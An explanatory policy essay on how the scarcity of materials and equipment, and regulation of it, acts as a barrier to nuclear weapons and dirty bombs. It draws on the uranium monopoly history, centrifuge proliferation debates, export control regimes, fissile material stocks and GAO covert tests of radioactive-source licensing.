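# Scarce materials and equipment as a safety barrier, and how regulation shapes it

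## What makes a dangerous technology's inputs hard to get

Some dangerous technologies are hard to acquire because few people can get their inputs, the materials, machines and services needed to make or run them. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Many chemical weapons need chemicals that governments control, an engineered virus may need synthetic DNA, and the largest AI models need many advanced chips. Governments license the sale of many inputs, restrict their export and inspect the people who hold them, in the hope that people who cannot get the inputs will be unable to build the technology.

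A weapon's materials can be hard to get for physical reasons or legal ones, and often for both. A material may be rare, or making it may take an enormous plant. Or any chemical supplier might be willing to sell it if the law did not forbid the sale. The mix of reasons matters because physical and legal barriers fail in different ways. A legislature can repeal a law and a smuggler can evade one, but uranium remains just as hard to enrich. An engineering advance can make enrichment easier even if no law changes.

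### Acquisition as a chain

Besides materials, someone trying to build a dangerous technology needs equipment, money, time, knowledge of how the technology works and the skill to make it. That skill includes tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot get from written instructions. The builder also needs secrecy, since police who learn of the project can end it. Because a project that lacks any one of these fails, analysts usually depict acquisition as a chain. Potter explains in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Michael Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, that the attacker has to complete every stage, so defenders can stop the project by blocking any one of them. A barrier that looks weak on its own may therefore still be worth having.

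The requirements also affect one another. Money buys equipment and hires skilled people, and time lets a group correct its mistakes. A scarce input makes secrecy harder to keep, because the group has to look for it among people it does not know. In *Atomic Obsession*, a sceptical book about nuclear fears, Mueller (2010) emphasises that plotters who need criminals to get their material expose themselves to extortion and to informers seeking reward money. He contrasts them with the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who never had to trust strangers, paid openly for flight training and carried weapons that passengers could then legally take on board. The hijackers needed no scarce input that would have forced them to risk exposure.

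### Intrinsic and legal scarcity

Intrinsic scarcity is scarcity that would exist without any rule, because the input is rare or very hard to make. Legal scarcity comes from a rule that limits who may buy, sell or own an input that would otherwise be easy to get. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine repealing the rule. The scarcity was legal if ordinary firms would soon sell the input to anyone who could pay, and intrinsic if buyers would still find almost none for sale. Intrinsic scarcity may not be permanent, because inputs that are hard to make now may become easier to make as industry improves.

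Law can act on scarcity in three ways, and they fail differently.

Regulation can make materials and equipment hard to get even when they would otherwise be plentiful. Such rules usually target dual-use goods, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also be used in weapons. One example is a chemical that factories buy by the tonne. This barrier is only as strong as its enforcement, because nothing else keeps the goods from a buyer.

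Law can also preserve an existing scarcity by guarding stocks and discouraging new producers, as it does with fissile material. A lapse in these controls may let some material out, but it does not give anyone the knowledge to make more.

Law can also decide who receives a scarce good without much changing the total supply. For example, few factories can make AI chips, and export rules determine which foreign buyers may have them. Such rules depend on a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the supply. If a rival supplier appears outside the law's reach, the rules redirect trade but do little to keep the good from restricted buyers.

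### A world with no intrinsic scarcity

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and later research established that a bomb requires fissile material, which is very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which no scarce material is needed and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

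In Bostrom's story, Szilard and the American government can try to restrict either the knowledge or the materials. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. The government might close every physics department, but idle students would guess the reason, employees would let it slip, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. Restricting the materials is also hard. A state could not abolish metal. It could ban glass and confiscate window panes, but shards would lie about the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries before the police came. Many cities burn anyway, and the survivors live with informants, raids and continuous monitoring. Bostrom describes this as the optimistic version. He concludes that, in the actual past, "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

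The inputs in the thought experiment are not scarce at all, so only law can make them hard to get, and restricting inputs as common as glass would come close to giving up civilization. Bostrom concludes from this that restricting materials and instruments works well against some threats but fails when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places, or when they are already everywhere by the time someone discovers the dangerous idea. A government can therefore be too late to control an input that it could have controlled ten years earlier.

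People disagree about how much the "easy nukes" story shows. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, had not yet seen data showing small groups growing more destructive over time, and he worried that extreme cases make poor guides to law. His objection is fair against using the story as a forecast, but weaker against the narrower point that nobody in 1933 chose how hard a bomb would be to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, extends that point. He first thought that, given a civilization's level of technology, physics determined whether an easy route to catastrophe exists, but later decided that it also depends on which materials happen to be available. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire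 is unknown until somebody learns enough chemistry to start one that never stops. On Earth, Nielsen notes, plutonium is protected both because no easy way of making it is known and because a treaty controls its distribution.

Some inputs are harder to get than glass and easier to get than plutonium, but are becoming more common. DNA synthesis machines are one example. Bostrom proposes that instead of letting anyone buy one, a state could have a small number of closely monitored providers sell synthesis as a service. Researchers would still get their DNA, but someone could inspect every order. The law would then maintain a control on access that the market was about to remove. By Bostrom's rule about timing, this works only if the state acts before the machines have spread.

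### How a licence works

Most controls on inputs take the form of a licence. The details vary more between countries and goods than the general procedure does. The procedure begins with a control list, the official list of goods that may be sold or exported only under a licence. Officials usually define a good by its technical properties, such as purity or performance, so that sellers can tell whether a product is covered. These definitions are hard to set because a wide one catches thousands of harmless sales, while a narrow one omits near-equivalents and encourages substitution, the replacement of a controlled input with another input, supplier or method.

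Someone who wants to trade in a listed good then applies for a licence. The applicant is normally the seller for exports and often the buyer for domestic purchases. The application names the good, the amount, the recipient and the intended use. Officials then carry out an end-use check, in which they ask who will really receive the good and what they will do with it. They compare the names with lists of barred people and firms, and consider whether the order makes sense for the customer. For example, they should question a small dental supplier that orders equipment for a large chemical plant. They then grant the licence, refuse it, or attach conditions such as a ban on resale.

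The seller keeps a record of each sale. Inspectors may later compare these records with the stock on hand, or visit the buyer to see whether the good is where the application said it would be. These steps exist because of diversion, in which a lawfully made good passes to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. Diversion often happens after an honest seller has delivered to an approved customer, when the end-use check is already over.

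A licence requirement shifts the difficulty from finding a material or piece of equipment to deceiving or avoiding officials, and its strength depends a good deal on people. According to Potter, Levi argues that guns, guards and gates matter at nuclear stores, but that protection is limited mainly by the staff's security habits and by whether political leaders will pay for the work. Levi wants governments to test their defences with exercises in which one team plays the attacker, because a procedure that looks complete on paper may never have been tried against a determined opponent.

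### Four tests of reliability

Policymakers need to know whom a barrier stops, for how long, how reliably, and how much it burdens lawful users. Calling a barrier "strong" leaves out most of this information.

How well scarce materials and equipment stop an actor depends on the actor's resources. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model of biological attacks to compare many weak actors with a few powerful ones. In the model, power is distributed very unequally, and an actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If an attack occurs, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. A long chain of steps therefore mainly hinders individuals and small groups. A state with its own industry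 can often make the materials and equipment it cannot buy.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that how long scarce inputs delay a weapon depends on who is trying to build it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States used one. Bostrom writes that spies helped, and that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The difficulty of getting the inputs therefore delayed a superpower by perhaps five or six years. It has so far stopped terrorist groups for more than seventy, since nobody believes that a non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have the bomb. Even a short delay can be valuable if someone makes use of it. Bostrom suggests that when a new technology still needs specialized equipment, screening the few people who work with that equipment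 could reduce the risk for several years while other defences are built.

How reliable a barrier must be depends on how much harm one failure would cause. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. If the weapon is a single bulky, low-yield bomb, most cities would probably survive even if some teams succeeded. If it is a disease that kills billions from one release, a barrier that stops 99 teams in a hundred is inadequate. An imperfect barrier can still deter people it would not have stopped. Potter reports that, according to several analysts, many terrorist organizations, including al Qaeda, avoid operations they expect to fail. He cites an estimate that between 35 and 70 percent of the cocaine leaving South America for the United States arrives. Drug smugglers can accept those odds because the shipments that arrive pay for the ones that are lost,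 but a group with one irreplaceable cargo may be unwilling to take the risk.

Barriers to obtaining materials and equipment burden lawful users with fees, delays and refused orders, and prevent some research from being done. Regulators can control a material very tightly with little burden on anyone if it has almost no civilian use, but controls on dual-use goods affect lawful users every day. This burden also affects how long a barrier lasts, because an industry that finds a rule burdensome will lobby to loosen it.

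### The arithmetic of a chain, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical project with five steps, a group has a 50 percent chance of passing each step, regardless of what happens at the others. Its chance of passing all five is 3.1 percent. If a government controls the material needed at any one step and cuts the chance of passing that step to 10 percent, the group's chance of completing the project falls to 0.6 percent, a fifth of what it was, whichever step the government chooses.

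That result assumes there is no other way past the step. If a second route, perhaps using a substitute material, works 30 percent of the time, the group fails the step only when both routes fail. Its pass rate is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 0.65, before the control and 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.37, afterwards. The same control, enforced just as well, therefore reduces the group's chance of success by a factor of about 1.8 instead of five.

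| Invented case | Pass rate at the controlled step | Chance of passing all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| One route, no control | 0.50 | 3.1% |
| One route, control | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| Two routes, no control | 0.65 | 4.1% |
| Two routes, control | 0.37 | 2.3% |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks with the same two formulas. It uses multiplication when an attacker needs every step, and the "both must fail" rule when either of two routes is enough.

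Repeated attempts also weaken a barrier. If there is no second route, the control divides each group's 3.1 percent chance of success by five. With ten independent attempts, this lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from about 27 percent to 6 percent. With a hundred attempts, it lowers that chance only by about half, from 96 percent to 47 percent.

### Why real steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances of clearing many barriers can give a very small chance of overall success, and people have based arguments on such figures. Mueller lists twenty barriers facing a terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb. He gives the group an even chance at each, which makes its overall chance about one in a million. At one chance in three per barrier, it is one in 3.5 billion. Levi's illustration, which Mueller quotes, has ten barriers and an 80 percent chance at each, for an overall chance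 of about 10 percent. The one-in-a-million and 10 percent results differ only because they assume different numbers of barriers and different chances of clearing each.

Multiplying the chances of passing each step is sound so long as each number is the chance for a group that has already passed the earlier steps. If an analyst instead estimates every step separately for an average group, the product will tend to be too low. Groups that reach the fourth step tend to have more money, discipline and skilled people than average, and those advantages help again at the fifth.

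A second invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of all groups are capable, with a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and half are hopeless, with a 0.1 chance. The average pass rate is still 0.5, but the chance that a randomly chosen group passes all five steps is now about 30 percent instead of 3.1 percent, and nearly all of the successes come from the capable half. Mueller concedes that his barriers may not be statistically independent, but answers that even a thousandfold correction to the longest odds would leave one in 3.5 million. A thousandfold correction may be too small. With the same mix of groups, the chance of passing twenty steps is about 6 percent, more than sixty thousand times the one-in-a-million figure. This is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism, since the capable half is far more capable than any terrorist group on record. It shows that the chance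 of success depends on how much ability varies among groups, which can't be seen from an average.

Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker. A theft that is noticed alerts the police and makes every later step harder. Mueller observes that a group that recruits for loyalty may end up short of competence. Steps also often succeed only partially. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that treating each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure is a strong assumption, because a partial success at one stage can change the odds at the next. For example, if a group accepts bad material in a hurry, the material will still be bad when the group tries to use it.

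Opponents can also change their plans in response to safeguards. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They attribute part of this range to chain models borrowed from engineering, where parts don't adapt to safeguards as terrorists do. After metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, for example, groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many civilians. Downes and Hobbs would still use the models to organize arguments and find where experts disagree, but not to forecast attacks. A government could then use them to work out what it needs to learn before controlling an input: how many groups that could manage everything else would fail without it, and what they would do instead.

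## Uranium and plutonium: scarcity that starts in physics

Governments have tried since the 1940s to control who can get the inputs to a nuclear bomb. The most common fissile materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. Both would be very hard to make even without legal restrictions, which is the main reason the real world differs from Bostrom's "easy nukes" story.

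Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. At its peak the project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

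Plutonium avoids this problem. A nuclear reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, and because plutonium is a different element, a chemical plant can extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. By Ord's figures, the uranium bomb cost the Americans about three times as much as the plutonium bomb. The cheaper route still took a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a large supply of uranium. Both routes require an industry and start with uranium ore.

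### The uranium monopoly

The first attempt to keep other countries from building a bomb focused on uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted to secure uranium for the Americans and deny it to others, especially the Soviet Union. His staff began with a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project, to find out where the world's uranium was. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), they went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries.

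In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. To keep the spending secret from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed not to let the Soviet Union have their uranium or their thorium, another metal that can be turned into fissile material.

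Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust*, a secret letter of December 3, reported how much uranium the Trust's countries controlled. Their share depended heavily on which uranium he counted. They had 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing it. The British Empire had 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that firms could soon develop, in South Africa, and Sweden had the rest. The Trust's countries had only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65 percent.

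The 97 percent figure therefore described existing production. Later accounts, including the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's, give it as a share of the world's ore, which makes the monopoly look more complete than Groves thought. He rated Russian resources "far inferior" to the Trust's and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also wrote that geologists might well find uranium in unexplored regions such as Manchuria, and that total control of the world's supply was impossible.

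### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

American officials and scientists disagreed widely about how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin compares their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years later (1950 to 1965) |
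| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 6 years later (1951) |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 5 years later (1951) |
| The physicist Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most likely |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, before every date in the table. The CIA made its forecast only 11 months before the test, yet its most likely date was almost four years too late. Groves's estimates varied with the conditions he assumed. In September 1945 he suggested 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace, and that November he told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

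People with more access to secret information tended to predict later dates for a Soviet bomb. Gordin traces part of the difference to the Trust's ore monopoly, which Groves knew about and most outside commentators did not. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Groves focused on factories and supplies, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

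Groves was right about the obstacles. In Gordin's account, the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves and the other forecasters underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome these obstacles. Groves's letter had treated the cost of poor ore as a barrier, though it would deter only a government that cared about the cost. Stalin could neglect an impoverished population without facing unrest, send prospectors across Central Asia and seize industrial plant from Central and Eastern Europe.

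Uranium also turned out to be reasonably plentiful once governments searched for it in earnest. People had thought it rare because few had looked for it before the war, when its main industrial use was as a yellow pigment. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the first Soviet supplies came mostly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, because mining the remote deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan required years of construction. By 1948 the Soviets were mining enough for industrial-scale enrichment.

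The monopoly probably delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, though nobody has measured the delay exactly. Ord cites the head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, who said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, the shortage was clearly holding the project back. But it can hardly have delayed the Soviets by many years. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Americans, who took about three and a half years, and the Soviets tested theirs four years after Hiroshima. They had started on the physics during the war and had spies in the Manhattan Project, so they might have finished somewhat sooner with plenty of ore. The monopoly was never likely to last much longer, because low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control.

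### Kemp's case that the barrier has fallen

Many countries could get ore, so the lasting barrier was the industry needed to turn it into fissile material. That industry became cheaper with the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. American, British and Soviet engineers tried centrifuges during the war and abandoned them, but small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made them work afterward. Ord estimates that they are about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods.

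*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the centrifuge has put a bomb within reach of nearly all states. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, reasons that the basic centrifuge has stayed the same since the 1960s while manufacturing has improved almost everywhere. A country that could not have built one in 1960 may now find it fairly easy, and would need neither foreign help nor any material that export controls could cover. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

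His evidence is mostly historical. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, draws a slightly different count from the same work, reporting that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. The criteria differ, but by either count about two-thirds of the countries succeeded with few resources or without outside help.

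Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect, so other governments might not learn about a plant in time to stop it. He concludes that policies built around technology will be inadequate, and that governments should pay more attention to the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a wish for status. Several countries that developed centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most such states are content to know that they could build one.

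Even so, he would keep some controls. According to Nextgov, he considers them useful for limiting the spread of high-performance centrifuges and for blocking routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges. He claims that controls on technology cannot permanently stop a determined and competent state.

### Testing Kemp against the weapons programmes

States that sought nuclear weapons have often relied on foreign supplies. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a 2007 study by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that materials and technologies supplied for peaceful purposes and then diverted played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation. It called all of these cases export control failures. A discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (2010) started from the similar premise that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop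 their programmes alone. Both predate Kemp's article and so do not answer it directly, but they describe a pattern that he has to explain.

Several countries' nuclear programmes drew on foreign supplies or designs. McGoldrick recounts in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that India used items from Canada and the United States to make its first nuclear device, which it tested in 1974. Iraq bought from Western firms. Stewart (2025) writes in *Finally a functional regime* that Pakistan's centrifuge programme began with designs that the scientist A. Q. Khan took from URENCO, a European enrichment company. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

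Kemp's supporters can reply that these states bought because it was quicker, and could have succeeded without buying. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thinks that several of the states that had help could have succeeded without it. This is plausible for some of them, but the countries that built centrifuges without help are a different group from those that wanted bombs. Italy and Sweden had strong industries and open access to foreign science, while the governments most eager for a bomb have often been isolated or badly run. A success rate of two-thirds across all centrifuge programmes may therefore overstate how many would-be nuclear powers could succeed without imports.

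Kemp partly accepts this point. He told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He said technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins says controls force a state to develop its own technology and spend time correcting faults. The delay may be enough if the government changes its policy in the meantime. Libya admitted to its nuclear programme in 2003 and gave it up.

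Another reply is that treaty commitments appear to have reduced the demand for weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to measure its effect. In the most advanced, a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu paired members with non-members, each in a particular year, that were similar in other respects, including their estimated likelihood of joining the treaty. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member a 1.14 percent chance. If those chances stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue weapons within ten years, compared with 11 percent of the members.

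This difference may be partly due to who joins. A government that has never wanted a bomb gives up little by signing, while one that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it from researchers as well as inspectors. Matching can adjust only for what researchers can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden factors would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. But of the 13 statistical studies they surveyed, only six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation. The others had mixed results or found no significant relationship. The treaty probably restrains states, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

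The finding does not count strongly against Kemp, because it concerns whether states try to get nuclear weapons, which is what he recommends working on. It suggests that rules can affect motives as well as supplies, since a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to try.

### How the rules preserve the scarcity

Export rules and inspections support each other. Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The article does not specify which equipment it covers (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Fifteen supplier states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met between 1971 and 1974 to settle the question, and the resulting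 Zangger Committee agreed on a list.

The article has large gaps. It does not cover technology such as reactor designs, or dual-use equipment that could help to make a weapon (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). Some important suppliers, including France, had not joined the treaty when India carried out its 1974 nuclear test. The test led the United States to bring the main exporting countries together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

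The guidelines that the group's fifteen governments published in 1978 left two gaps. France had refused to make sales conditional on inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, and the members had not agreed on any controls for dual-use goods. Stewart found in British archives that the group then did not meet again until 1991. This was partly because President Carter's administration had turned its attention to reprocessing. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but Pakistan was already moving towards enrichment and buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. Britain had learned of this by 1976. Because the group was not meeting, Britain approached other suppliers separately, and agreement on even a few controls took several years.

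Iraq took advantage of the same gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much its weapons programme had bought from Western companies. In response, the group adopted controls on dual-use goods in 1992 and made inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities a condition of new nuclear sales. France joined the NPT the same year. The group later added a "catch-all" rule, which covers unlisted goods if they may be intended for a nuclear explosive.

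The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) has 48 participating governments, which have agreed to update its control lists as technology changes. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own laws and licences. McGoldrick (c. 2011) points out that the group decides by consensus and cannot punish or expel a member. In 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India from the rule on inspections. Russia had already used two exceptions to the rule to sell to India, and China cited one of them to justify its plan to supply more reactors to Pakistan. Some countries outside the group regard it as a cartel that denies them peaceful technology.

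The group has a better record on the technologies that matter most for fissile material. According to McGoldrick, no member since the 1970s had transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without such plants. The dangerous sales he describes came from outside the group, mainly from Pakistan and North Korea. The group could make its members more careful, but it could not stop a country that already had the technology from passing it on.

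Safeguards have also improved after failures. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on whether states were misusing the sites and materials they had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret programme. The IAEA then committed to looking for undeclared activities as well, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which strengthens its inspection powers. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* credits inspectors with helping to expose activities in Iran and North Korea, but notes that they largely missed a site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. No country has made a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty before its first test in 2006.

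Building a bomb is already difficult, and together the rules make it slower and riskier. A state that imports nuclear equipment openly must admit inspectors. To avoid them, it has to deceive a supplier or develop the technology itself, and either may take years and lead to discovery. Both are still possible, especially if Kemp is right about centrifuges.

### States, terrorist groups and existing stocks

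Kemp's argument applies to states. Even a simple centrifuge programme needs a site, a staff and years of organized research, and Libya struggled with the resources of a government. A terrorist group would find it far harder. Its realistic option is to steal or buy fissile material that a state has already made. (The radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry are a different material and cannot produce a nuclear explosion.)

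Different policies therefore matter for states and terrorist groups. A state with a capable industry is held back by the time and cost, the risk of discovery and its own view of whether a bomb is worth having. For a terrorist group, the barrier is the security of other people's stocks. If a guard sells material to the group, it skips the step that took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Weak export controls would help the group only indirectly, by allowing more states to produce material that someone might steal, even if those states never intend to share it.

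Existing stocks are large. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the beginning of 2025.

| Tonnes, start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
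| Under international safeguards or other monitoring | About 8 | 165 |

The uranium figures cover only material that has not been used in a reactor. A little under a tenth of the total is under safeguards or other monitoring, including about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that American inspectors probably no longer visit. The nuclear-armed states hold most of the rest, and outsiders cannot check how well they account for it. States without nuclear weapons own about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, all under safeguards. Japan owns nearly all of that plutonium.

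Efforts to reduce the stocks have stalled. In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised to eliminate some of the material from their weapons programmes. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States that October. According to IPFM, India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, Israel is believed to be producing plutonium, and North Korea can produce both plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

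Iran is the most urgent uncertainty. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A bomb needs about 90 percent. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and in a report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the other enrichment plants, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has never inspected the Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear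 material.

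## Licences and precursor controls: scarcity made by law

Unlike plutonium, most goods on control lists would not be scarce if governments stopped regulating them. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, pharmacies sell cold medicine that illicit drug makers can turn into methamphetamine, and farms and factories buy chemicals that can also go into explosives. The law makes these goods scarce only for the people it excludes, so the safety barrier depends on the check on buyers.

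Investigators for the US Congress have tested one such check by trying to buy radioactive material under false pretences. Researchers have also measured what happens to illegal drugs when governments restrict the chemicals needed to make them. Drug markets are one of the few settings where researchers can observe the effect of an input control, because prices, purity and hospital admissions are recorded.

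### Covert tests of radioactive-source licensing

A "dirty bomb" would use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In the United States, anyone who wants to hold sources of such material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state to which the NRC has handed over licensing. Regulators rank quantities of material in five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, someone who handled unshielded category 1 material would probably suffer permanent injury within minutes. Category 3 material could do the same after several hours but would be unlikely to kill. NRC's strictest security rules cover only categories 1 and 2.

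The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has published the results of three covert tests of this system.

| Report | What investigators attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | To get a licence and arrange purchases | Got a licence, and sellers agreed to supply a dangerous total amount |
| 2016 | To get licences for three fictitious companies | Regulators refused two and granted one |
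| 2022 | To buy material without a valid licence | Two orders succeeded and one failed |

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) attributes the two refusals to officials who visited the companies' premises and looked closely at what they found. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key aspects of the business. GAO then got sellers to agree to supply enough category 3 material to make up a category 2 quantity. NRC responded by further training the officials who make these visits, and in 2019 it updated the guidance they must follow for applicants they do not know.

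GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a 2022 test of sellers in which investigators bought a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from two American vendors, then refused delivery so that the material went back safely. According to NRC, a third order failed because someone recognized the licence as fraudulent.

The tests prove that the controls can fail, but they are much too small to show how often they do. When two of three orders succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent. Pooling the 2016 and 2022 results would not help much, because one test examined how officials grant licences and the other examined how sellers check them.

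Unlike real plotters, the investigators did not risk prison, so they could keep trying after a refusal. A terrorist group whose order aroused suspicion might soon have faced a police investigation. But GAO put little effort into its 2016 deception, and a group with more at stake might have been more convincing.

A licence check also does not stop people who already have lawful access. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security office responsible for countering such weapons considers trusted insiders the most likely people to attempt a dirty bomb attack. In April 2019 an employee of an Arizona company stole three radioactive sources, intending to release the material in public. NRC officials told GAO that such incidents are rare.

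### The regulator's reply

NRC accepted much of the 2022 finding. It agreed that sellers should have to verify category 3 licences with the regulator, reminded licence holders of their existing duties, and sped up work on a new rule. The rule then failed because the commissioners split 2–2 on whether to propose it, with the fifth seat vacant, NRC officials told GAO in March 2024. In June 2024, the staff said they had no plans to take it up again.

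The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in September 2024 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not implemented 11 of the 18 radiological security recommendations it had received from GAO since 2012. Three other federal bodies had together fully implemented 21 of their 22.

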